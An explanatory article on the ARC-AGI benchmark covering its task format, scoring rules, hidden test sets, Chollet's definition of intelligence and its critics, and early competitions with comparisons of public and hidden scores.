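# ARC-AGI: what the benchmark measures, and what independent re-runs of reported scores have found

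## What an ARC-AGI task is and how a score is checked

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests that measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much new skill a system gains relative to the built-in knowledge and experience it starts from. The series now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive games without instructions and is scored differently.

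The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024, runs the benchmark. It publishes some tasks, keeps others hidden, tests commercial AI models on hidden ones and holds a yearly competition for open-source solutions. Its funding comes from donations, including some from AI companies whose models it tests. The foundation says it discloses all donors and gives none of them privileged access to the hidden tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) reported ARC-AGI results in 2025 in the documents that accompany their models. Such a score is useful only if another tester running the same system would get about the same result. Re-runs sometimes match the reported score and sometimes don't, and several possible reasons for a mismatch are innocent.

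### A task, worked through

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task starts with a few pairs of grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The test-taker then gets another input grid and has to supply its output. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that every task follows a different logic, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, and that no task requires language or facts about the world. Test-takers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning basic ideas such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals.

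In the first pair of an invented task, the input is a black grid six cells wide, with a two-by-two red square near the top and two separate blue cells below it. The output is a single row of three red cells. The output's colour could come from the largest shape, the topmost shape or the most common colour other than black, and its length could be the number of shapes or half the width of the grid. In the second pair, a grid five cells wide has one yellow cell at the top and a green bar of three cells at the bottom, and the output is a row of two green cells. This rules out the topmost shape and half the width. The third input has a blue bar of three cells and four scattered red cells, and the output is a row of five blue cells. Red cells outnumber blue ones there, so the colour must come from the largest shape, and the length from the number of shapes. The test grid has a yellow two-by-two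 square and five scattered green cells, so the answer is a row of six yellow cells.

Only that exact grid earns credit. The test-taker has to choose the grid's height and width as well as fill in the cells, so a row of five yellow cells fails, as does a column of six. Some teams track the share of correct cells while they develop a system, but official scores ignore it. Each test-taker gets two attempts, so a solver who misunderstood the third pair could submit six green cells first and six yellow cells second and still pass. ARC Prize's public task repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, applies the two-attempt limit to both people and machines, though one line of its instructions still allows three, apparently a leftover from an older rule.

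Some tasks have more than one test grid. Of the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 that the foundation tried out on volunteers, 68% had one test grid, 29% had two and nearly all the rest had three, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Under the repository's rule, a test-taker solves a task only by getting every test grid right. Under the competition rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the score is an average over test grids, so getting one of two right still adds to the score. The same answers can therefore produce different percentages under the two rules.

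The colours are for human viewers, while the task files store each cell as a digit from 0 to 9, so a language model can read the whole puzzle as text. The smallest example in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has two-by-two grids. One input cell holds a digit other than 0, and all four output cells hold that digit.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle measures learning only as long as the solver has not met it before. The foundation therefore divides its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public set, practise on it and report scores for it. It has a training part, which introduces the format and contains many easy tasks, and an evaluation part, which developers use to test their systems. The semi-private set consists of unpublished tasks on which the foundation tests commercial models. The private set, also unpublished, serves only to score competition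 entries that run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* give these numbers of tasks:

| | Public, training | Public, evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The semi-private set is only "semi" private because a company that sells access to a model runs it on its own servers. To test such a model on a hidden task, the foundation has to send the company the task, and the task's secrecy then depends on the company. The foundation requires agreements under which the company keeps none of the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year so that less depends on the older tasks. ARC Prize still acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. For the private set, competitors instead upload a complete program to Kaggle, a website for data-science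 contests, where it runs without internet access.

Scores can leak information about a test set even if no competitor ever sees the tasks. Suppose a team changes its program, gains one point by solving one more of 100 tasks, and keeps the change. After hundreds of such rounds, the program contains many changes that were kept only because they happened to suit those 100 tasks. This leads to overfitting, which means that a system does better on the tasks used in its development than on new ones of the same kind. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the competitions from 2020 to 2024 gave out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, entrants see their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, but the private set decides the final ranking.

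Contamination is the more direct problem of test tasks, or close copies of them, appearing in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid for the public set because AI companies train language models on material from GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the tasks. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, GitHub also holds the answers to the public evaluation tasks and example programs from past contests. A model trained on this material may solve public tasks partly from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

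### Who ran the test, and with what settings

A self-reported score is one that a system's builders publish themselves, usually for the public set. For a verified score, the ARC Prize Foundation runs the system itself on hidden tasks. The foundation lists both kinds, but its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers post their results, warns that the foundation cannot confirm the authenticity of self-reported scores. "Re-run" is a broader term for any repeat test by someone other than the maker, on public or hidden tasks, to check a reported score.

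A test's configuration is everything the tester decides in advance besides the tasks. It includes the version of the model, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), the number of samples (separate tries at the same question, from which a program may pick the best), the prompt, and any tools, such as the ability to run code. The ARC Prize Foundation's test software, *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), reads such settings from a short file that lists the model's exact name, the maximum length of its answer, and the "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. By default, the foundation gives models no tools.

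The configuration also includes the harness, the software that shows the model the task, keeps its history and passes on its answers. For a grid puzzle, a simple harness can send one message and receive one grid back. A more elaborate one might request hundreds of candidate solutions from the model, test each on the example pairs and return the failures for repair. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a model makes a series of moves, the harness also determines how much of the earlier play stays in the model's context.

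### Why two scores for "the same model" differ

Suppose a company reports 60% for a model and another tester gets 45%. Six things could explain the gap:

1. The two tests used different tasks.
2. They used different versions of the model.
3. The model had more computing effort in one test than in the other.
4. The harness differed.
5. Someone made an error or a false claim.
6. The gap is due to chance.

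A system may score lower on hidden tasks than on public ones because of overfitting or contamination, or because the hidden tasks are harder. The public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 turned out to be easier than the hidden ones, so even a system without overfitting or contamination tends to score lower on the hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the three evaluation sets, and it expects AI systems' scores to agree about as closely if there is no overfitting. A large drop from public to hidden tasks is therefore stronger evidence of overfitting or contamination on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

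A company can demonstrate one version of a model and later sell another under the same name. Computing effort is harder to account for because it has no natural upper limit. Chollet and colleagues argue that once a system searches for its answers, a score can be attributed only to a method together with its computing budget. They estimated that a 2024 method, in which a language model writes and repairs candidate programs, could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it went through about 100 million programs per task. The foundation spends at most $10,000 on a run, while a company testing its own model can spend as much as it likes. Because scores depend on computing effort, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows one model as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort.

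Small differences in the harness and its settings can noticeably change a score. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI compared the software packages that testers use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The packages differed in prompts and temperature, and one model's score ranged from 74 to 80% depending on the configuration. Epoch AI concluded that differences in set-up and in access to the model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. Anthropic traced a discrepancy with the official leaderboard of another benchmark to the way its test machines enforced memory limits. On the ARC-AGI leaderboard, tasks that a model leaves unfinished count as wrong, so a limit on the length of answers can also lower a score.

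The company may have scored its answers with faulty code, or the second tester may have garbled the prompt. The company may also have knowingly reported a false score, but the difference between the two scores is not enough to distinguish this from an honest mistake.

Chance can also affect a score in two ways. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The 100 or 120 tasks in a set are also a small sample of those the foundation could have written. If a system's long-run success rate on similar tasks is *p*, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, 4.6 with 120 and 2.5 with 400. Two scores near 50% from separate sets of 120 can therefore differ by almost 13 points before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Matching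 the sets for difficulty should narrow the range somewhat, but a single system's scores can still miss the one-point agreement by several points without any overfitting.

If both testers use the same tasks, only the model's own randomness remains, and the range shrinks. A model that always solves 40 of 120 tasks, never solves another 40 and solves each of the last 40 half the time would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points for a single run and 3.7 points for the difference between two runs. Verified scores contain this noise too, because the foundation runs each test only once. Epoch AI applied this sort of formal check to the GPQA scores that companies report for their own models. Epoch's own measurements had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a company's figure had to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

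A score fails to reproduce, in the strict sense, when a tester uses the same tasks and the same configuration and gets a different score, by more than chance can explain. Somebody has then made an error or a false claim. A score that drops on hidden tasks may still be reproducible on the public set, and the mistake is to read the public score as a measure of performance on new puzzles. If the model version, effort or harness differs, the two testers have measured different systems. Outsiders can seldom apply the strict test in full to commercial models, because it requires the exact version, the prompt, the number of samples and the harness, and the company may not have published all of these or may have withdrawn the version. A tester who then gets a lower score knows that the claim did not hold under the new conditions, but not whether it was true under the original ones.

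## 2019: Chollet's definition of intelligence and the first test

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI tasks to go with an argument about what tests of AI should measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that researchers mostly judged an AI system by its skill at a particular task, such as chess or labelling photographs. This works fairly well for people. A strong chess player had to learn the game from scratch in a limited number of hours, so their skill is some evidence of a general ability to learn. Skill is much weaker evidence for a machine, because developers can give it as much skill as they like by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, or by supplying so much training data that hardly anything in the test is new to the system.

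Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, got much of its skill from its engineers, who wrote its search procedure and its rules for judging positions specifically for chess. It could do nothing else. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, relied on training data. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 and reached professional level with a small fraction of the game's characters, but within days of its public release some players found strategies that beat it reliably. With unlimited data, a program could look up the right response to every situation in a table, and it would show perfect skill without learning anything. Skill gained in these ways can be very useful, but much of the intelligence behind it belongs to the developers.

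### Generalisation, and to whom a task is new

Chollet focuses on how far a system's skill extends beyond the situations it has prepared for. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game doesn't generalise, because no position is new to it. An image classifier trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs shows local generalisation when it correctly labels a new picture of the same sort. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen would qualify. The next level, extreme generalisation, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples of it are biological, and humans are the clearest.

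It also matters whether a situation is new to the system's developer. A chess program may face a position that has never occurred before, but its programmers knew the rules of chess and wrote the program accordingly. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Testing for it requires tasks the developer hasn't seen, because a developer who has studied the tasks can build that knowledge into the program even if the tasks are kept out of the training data.

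### The definition as a formula

Chollet turned the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency into a formula, which also takes account of how difficult the generalisation is. In simplified form, with "priors" for the knowledge a system starts with, it reads:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also gives each task a weight and averages over the possible courses of training. To put knowledge and difficulty on one scale, Chollet borrows a measure from algorithmic information theory. The complexity of a piece of information, *H*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The "solution" to a task is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. The terms then have these meanings:

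- **Skill** is the level of performance that the tester requires on the task.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch and 800 bits for someone who can copy from the untrained system, the priors are 0.2.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training offers and the system does not yet have, added up over all the steps of training and divided by the length of the solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when training repeats it.
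- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the best possible program for the training examples. It is 0 if these already cover everything in the test, and 1 if they are no help.

Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and take a course of ten lessons, each with 30 bits of relevant information. The fast learner absorbs every lesson the first time, so it receives 300 bits and its experience is 0.3. The slow learner absorbs only 3 bits of each lesson at a time, so it has to take the whole course ten times. The first time, each lesson contains 30 bits it lacks, the second time 27, and so on down to 3. That adds up to 165 bits per lesson and 1,650 in all, so its experience is 1.65. For both systems, the priors and the lessons supply 500 of the 1,000 bits, and the system has to work out the other half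 itself. Both reach the same skill, which the table sets at 1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| Contribution of this task | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The fast learner and the slower one would tie on a leaderboard of skill, but the task adds 3.7 times as much to the fast learner's intelligence. If the developers write the complete solution into the program, the priors are 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 0, so the task contributes 0 however well the system performs. The contribution is also 0 if the training examples cover everything in the test.

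### Terms that nobody can compute

The formula can't produce a number for any real system. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on *H*, and no program can compute *H* in general. If one could, a short program could go through all possible strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A working solution puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but there is no general way to find out how much shorter the shortest one is.

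The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of *H*, and raises a second problem, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts *H* by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio, and adding a constant to both its terms can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, the missing part of the solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both take a million bits more, the difficulty is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich grants that testers could agree on one compact language in advance, though *H* would still be uncomputable. Gurevich doesn't think the rest of Chollet's approach depends on this mathematics, and that seems right, because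 the idea that skill should count for less when it took more preparation makes sense without it.

Other researchers have looked for workable substitutes. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) proposes a computable approximation to generalisation difficulty, based on how much a system's internal model has to change to cope with something new. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) estimates how much information a learner needs on top of the training data. ARC-AGI uses neither method; an ARC-AGI-1 score measures only skill, and the test's design has to roughly control the other terms.

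### Core knowledge

A fair comparison between people and machines requires similar starting knowledge, or priors. Nobody can remove a person's priors, so Chollet restricted the test to those that practically all people have. He took the list from developmental psychology. In a 2007 abstract that Gurevich quotes, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler describe four systems of core knowledge, for objects, actions, number and space, and a possible fifth for social partners.

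Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that the experimenter shows an infant the same scene until the infant loses interest, and then a scene that differs in one respect. An infant who looks longer at the new scene has noticed the difference. Researchers can use this to test whether babies notice when, for example, one solid object seems to pass through another. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* says that infants expect objects not to blink in and out of existence, and expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently.

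Chollet based the elements of his grid puzzles on these findings. Connected cells of one colour can count as an object, which may continue to exist when hidden behind another object or stop when it touches one. The puzzles use numbers below about ten. Their geometry includes lines, symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. The grids have no time dimension, but a solver can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful action, such as drawing a path to a target.

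### From the definition to the test

The design of ARC-AGI-1 follows from the terms of the formula. Systems have to generalise because each task has a different logic and 200 of the tasks are hidden. The few example pairs limit experience by giving everyone the same small amount of information about the rule. Chollet also tried to write tasks that would be hard to mass-produce, since a developer with a task generator could give a system skill through practice data alone. This protection later weakened. Chollet and colleagues report that by 2024 other researchers had released 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks.

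ARC-AGI excludes language and facts about the world because people learn them after birth, in widely varying amounts, and because a language model starts with far more of them than any person. The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, but ARC-AGI test-takers construct the answer instead of choosing it from a list.

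Human performance looks different depending on whether one counts the tasks that at least one person solved or takes the average person's score. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task, according to Chollet and colleagues. A later New York University study found that, for 99% of the public evaluation tasks, at least one of ten online workers reached the solution. The average score on the same set was 64%, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Nearly every task is therefore "easy for humans" in the sense that somebody can solve it without training, but a machine scoring 70% would already be above the average worker.

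Chollet listed several weaknesses of the test in 2019. Nobody had measured how much generalisation each task required, or checked whether people's scores predicted their performance at anything else. The thousand tasks might also overlap enough for a program to solve many of them with a shortcut that required little intelligence. Chollet planned public competitions partly to find out, because he expected contestants to soon discover any shortcut that existed.

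### A rival definition

The best-known alternative has no term for preparation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They imagine an agent that acts in every environment a computer could simulate and receives rewards for success. Its intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

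Here π is the agent, μ an environment and *V* the total reward the agent can expect there. *K* is the complexity of the environment, again the length of a shortest program, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue would score very low because it succeeds in only one, fairly complex environment. Chollet also rates it low, but because its engineers supplied the skill. Legg and Hutter would call an agent with ready-made strategies for a great many environments highly intelligent, but on Chollet's account its performance is little evidence of intelligence until it meets something its makers had not prepared it for.

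Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a persuasive argument against counting brain size, but Chollet's formula doesn't count brain size or computing power either. It counts information, and Legg and Hutter's definition also gives some credit for using information efficiently, because an agent that learns quickly from past data tends to collect more reward.

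Legg and Hutter's measure has the practical advantage of depending only on behaviour. Chollet's requires knowing what was in the system at the start and what it trained on, which AI companies rarely disclose in full. But Legg and Hutter's measure is no easier to calculate, because *K*, like *H*, is uncomputable. They also acknowledge that a different choice of reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. For a benchmark, Chollet's idea is more useful, because modern models train on so much data that a tester has to ask how much of a score comes from preparation.

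The ARC Prize Foundation has added a kind of efficiency that the 2019 formula lacks. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* calls for every score to be reported with its cost, since using more computing can also raise accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost per task is easy to measure, but it doesn't measure priors or experience, since a model that had memorised the answers would be very cheap to run.

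### Does learning efficiency amount to intelligence?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition would make people less intelligent as they grow up. Something like this could follow, because an adult's greater knowledge counts as priors and goes into the denominator. Whether that is absurd depends on whether "intelligence" should include what a person already knows, and people use the word both ways. Chen also misreads the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, whereas Chollet objects that unlimited data hides how well a system generalises.

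Chen has a better objection, which concerns learning curves. One student may reach 90% quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and later learns faster. Chollet's formula deals with this by fixing a required level of skill, but the first student may then rank higher at 90% and the second at 99%. The definition gives no reason to prefer one level over another.

In a reply that Gurevich prints, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model can match the loose everyday notion of intelligence. For ARC-AGI, an answer would need evidence that scores predict how well people or machines learn other things, which Chollet said was missing in 2019.

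### Why human priors?

Chen also considers the definition human-centred. Chollet agrees and defends the choice. He argues that no learner is good at everything and that humans are more specialised than they feel. People are close to optimal at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. A test of all conceivable tasks would therefore reveal little about ability on the tasks people care about, and Chollet sees no sensible way to choose among tasks without a human reference point.

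Core knowledge may not be as universal as the test assumes. *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* notes that researchers have drawn their infant subjects almost exclusively from a narrow range of children, which weakens the case for generalizing to all humans. Chollet conceded that psychologists might not yet understand these priors well and that the puzzles might not capture them properly.

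Machines and people also don't take quite the same test, since a language model usually reads digits instead of seeing colours. This makes equal priors hard to arrange, because people rely on their eyesight while the model receives the grid already divided into cells. Beger and colleagues measured the effect of the input format with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's model o3, at medium reasoning effort and without tools, solved 77.1% of them as text and 5.6% as images. Human participants, who saw images, solved 73%.

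### From grid puzzles to generality

A system that does well at these puzzles might still be poor at learning anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence so narrowly that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Pfister and Jud, argues that a program can solve such puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. This works because the program can immediately check each candidate rule against the example pairs, which many problems outside the benchmark don't allow.

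*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) stresses that a correct answer also doesn't show how the solver found it. Beger and colleagues tested this by asking models to state their rules as well as their answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle of the input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least frequent values, sorted them by their digits and took the second smallest. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so this rule was unrelated to the puzzle's idea, but it fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. With text input, the best models stated the intended idea considerably less often than humans did. With images, by contrast, models often described the right idea but failed to draw the grid.

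The scores are still meaningful despite this evidence. A rule based on coincidences in the examples will often fail on the test grid, so a system that solves most hidden tasks must be picking up a good deal of real structure. But it may not represent that structure in a form that carries over to other problems. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 task has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

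Chollet's claims for the test have become more modest. In his 2019 paper, he argued that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In January 2025, shortly after o3's first high scores on ARC-AGI-1, he described that version as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his website. Chollet said that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but rather little about how close a system was to a human. The later claim fits the evidence better, though people could object that the target moves whenever a machine reaches it.

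## 2020 to 2024: competitions and the first gaps between public and hidden scores

The first ARC-AGI competition took place on Kaggle in 2020. The winning program solved 20% of the private tasks by brute force, the kind of shortcut Chollet had expected contestants to find. Scores then rose slowly. According to Chollet and colleagues, AI companies scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on the private tasks was still only about a third.

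In ARC Prize 2024, a contest with over 1,400 teams and a $600,000 prize for passing 85%, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The top team, MindsAI, didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. The ARChitects came second with 53.5% and took first place among the eligible entries.

### Search over hand-written operations

According to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, contestants in 2020 tried decision trees, genetic algorithms and vision models, but none of these worked without hand-written core knowledge. Many contestants wrote a library of small grid operations, such as finding an object, rotating it or enlarging it. A program can then search for a task's rule by trying every pair of operations in the library, which is enough to solve one task that requires cutting out an object and repeating it once horizontally.

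The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, known as icecuber, took this approach furthest. His program applied operations to the input grids and pieces of them, then applied more operations to the results, until some combination reproduced the example outputs. The computation this search needs grows quickly with the number of steps. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step chains and 100 million four-step chains, so the method suits short rules made of operations that the programmer thought of in advance.

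When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the 2020 entries for ARC-AGI-1, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, always with some form of brute-force search. Nearly half of the private tasks could therefore be solved by a method that depends on computing power and the programmer's own knowledge. No contestant could have scored 49% by combining the entries, because choosing the right entry for each task would require knowing the answers.

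### Test-time training

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. In test-time training, the system adjusts the weights again for each new puzzle before answering. It trains on the puzzle's example pairs, which come with their outputs, unlike the test grid. With three pairs, it can hide the third output, have the model predict it from the first two pairs, and adjust the weights if the prediction is wrong. It can then hide a different pair's output, and make more practice puzzles by swapping colours, rotating or mirroring the grids, and reordering the examples.

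MindsAI combined test-time training with voting. The model solved several rotated and mirrored versions of each puzzle, and the system turned the answers back to the original orientation and chose the most common one. Voting helps because a puzzle has many possible wrong answers, so wrong attempts seldom agree with each other. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports that MindsAI's model scored 5% on the private set by itself, 13% with voting and 39% with both voting and test-time training.

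These gains also depended on extensive practice with ARC-like puzzles before the test. A larger model with about a tenth of the practice data did better without the two techniques, scoring 10%, but reached only 26% with both. Cole and Osman argue that practice gives the model useful habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example, rather than memorised solutions. They may be right, but Chollet's formula still counts the practice as experience, which reduces the credit for the 39%.

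### Greenblatt's programs

Contest entries had to run offline, which excluded commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried GPT-4o outside the contest. As Greenblatt (2024) explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had the model write Python programs for the rule instead of drawing the answer. The method had four steps for each task:

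1. Show GPT-4o the grids as images and in several text formats, with hand-written examples of careful reasoning.
2. Ask it for about 5,000 programs that turn the inputs into the outputs.
3. Pick the 12 most promising failures, show the model what each one actually produced, and ask for about 3,000 corrected versions in total.
4. Run the programs that fit all the examples on the test grid, and submit the most common answers.

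This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. Without the corrections in step 3, it solved 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that he would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50% without corrections.

Some of this skill came from Greenblatt, who spent about six days on the project. With 1,024 programs per task and no corrections, he scored 25% with his first prompt and 30% with his best. He argued that GPT-4o must still learn something from the examples, because a few thousand random Python programs would not include the right one. This is a good argument against the view that language models can only retrieve what they have memorised, although needing thousands of guesses per puzzle does not suggest quick learning.

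Greenblatt presented his 50% on the public set as a record because the best earlier score he knew of was 34%, which MindsAI had scored on the private set. A commenter pointed out that the MindsAI system had scored 52% on the public set. Greenblatt had assumed that the two sets were about equally hard, as their makers intended. According to another commenter, Chollet had said that he wrote the private tasks last and that they were "more unique and more diverse". Greenblatt replied that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known about the 52%, and he added a correction to his post.

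### The June 2024 comparison

The semi-private set, which the foundation introduced in mid-2024, made it possible to test GPT-4o on hidden tasks. Later that June, ARC Prize published the first systematic comparison of public and hidden scores:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| icecuber (2020) | 39% | 17% | −22 |
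| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | −3.5 |

Greenblatt's public score is lower here than in his post, probably because the configuration changed. He scored 50% with three attempts per task and 48% with two. The verified run also used only 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize, about a quarter of the original number. If each doubling adds 3 points, using a quarter as many programs would lower the score by another 6 points, to 42%. The exact match with the verified score is partly luck, because the score on his original 100 tasks had a standard error of 5 points.

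Greenblatt's method had the highest hidden score in the table, but MindsAI's system wasn't among those tested. His 43% was higher than MindsAI's 34% on the private set. However, he estimated that he had used more than 1,000 times as much computing per task as earlier entries, so the two results came from very different conditions.

### Why some scores dropped

ARC Prize didn't know why the hidden scores were lower, but it offered four possible explanations: the small number of tasks, contamination, overfitting, and an unmeasured difference in difficulty. The easiest to check is whether the drops could be chance, given so few tasks. If icecuber's public score covers all 400 tasks, its drop of 22 points is almost five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The drops for Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are each less than two standard errors, so each could be chance. Chance could also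 have lowered all three scores together, because the models attempted the same 100 hidden tasks, and that selection may have been unusually hard.

Icecuber's drop could come from overfitting or harder hidden tasks, but not from contamination, because the program contains no language model. If the hidden tasks were harder by the same amount for every system, Greenblatt's score should have dropped too. He developed his method mainly on the easier training tasks and tuned it a little on 100 public evaluation tasks, which he excluded from his reported result. Wind could study all the public tasks while choosing icecuber's operations. The comparison suggests that overfitting caused at least part of icecuber's drop.

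It also provides some evidence about GPT-4o. If the model had seen the public answers in training and this had greatly helped Greenblatt's method, the method's score should have fallen on hidden tasks. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o without his method, because a memorised answer grid is more useful to a model that produces the grid directly than to one that writes a program. Contamination could still account for part of the fall from 9% to 5%.

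The comparison doesn't show how much of any drop is due to each cause. Greenblatt's one-point rise has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so his method could be 10 points worse on hidden tasks and still have produced these scores. Tasks can also be harder for one system than for another. If the hidden rules have more steps, or use ideas that appear in few public tasks, a fixed library of operations will fail on them more often than a model that can write any program. That could be called either harder tasks or overfitting, since the library suits the public tasks because its author had seen them.

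The two hidden sets seem to be similar. Icecuber solved 20% of the private tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set and, according to Chollet and colleagues, 56% on the semi-private set. Their result is also mildly reassuring because competitions had given out thousands of scores on the private tasks, and a system closely fitted to those tasks should have done worse on the newer semi-private set. With only 100 tasks in each set, however, the comparison could easily miss an effect of several points.

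By the end of 2024, other systems had overtaken Greenblatt's on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 53.6% for Jeremy Berman's system, which had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per task, using the best ones as starting points for new variants. The same model scored 14% on its own. A team from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% by training a model on 400,000 artificial tasks and then using test-time training. OpenAI's o3 passed both scores soon afterwards.

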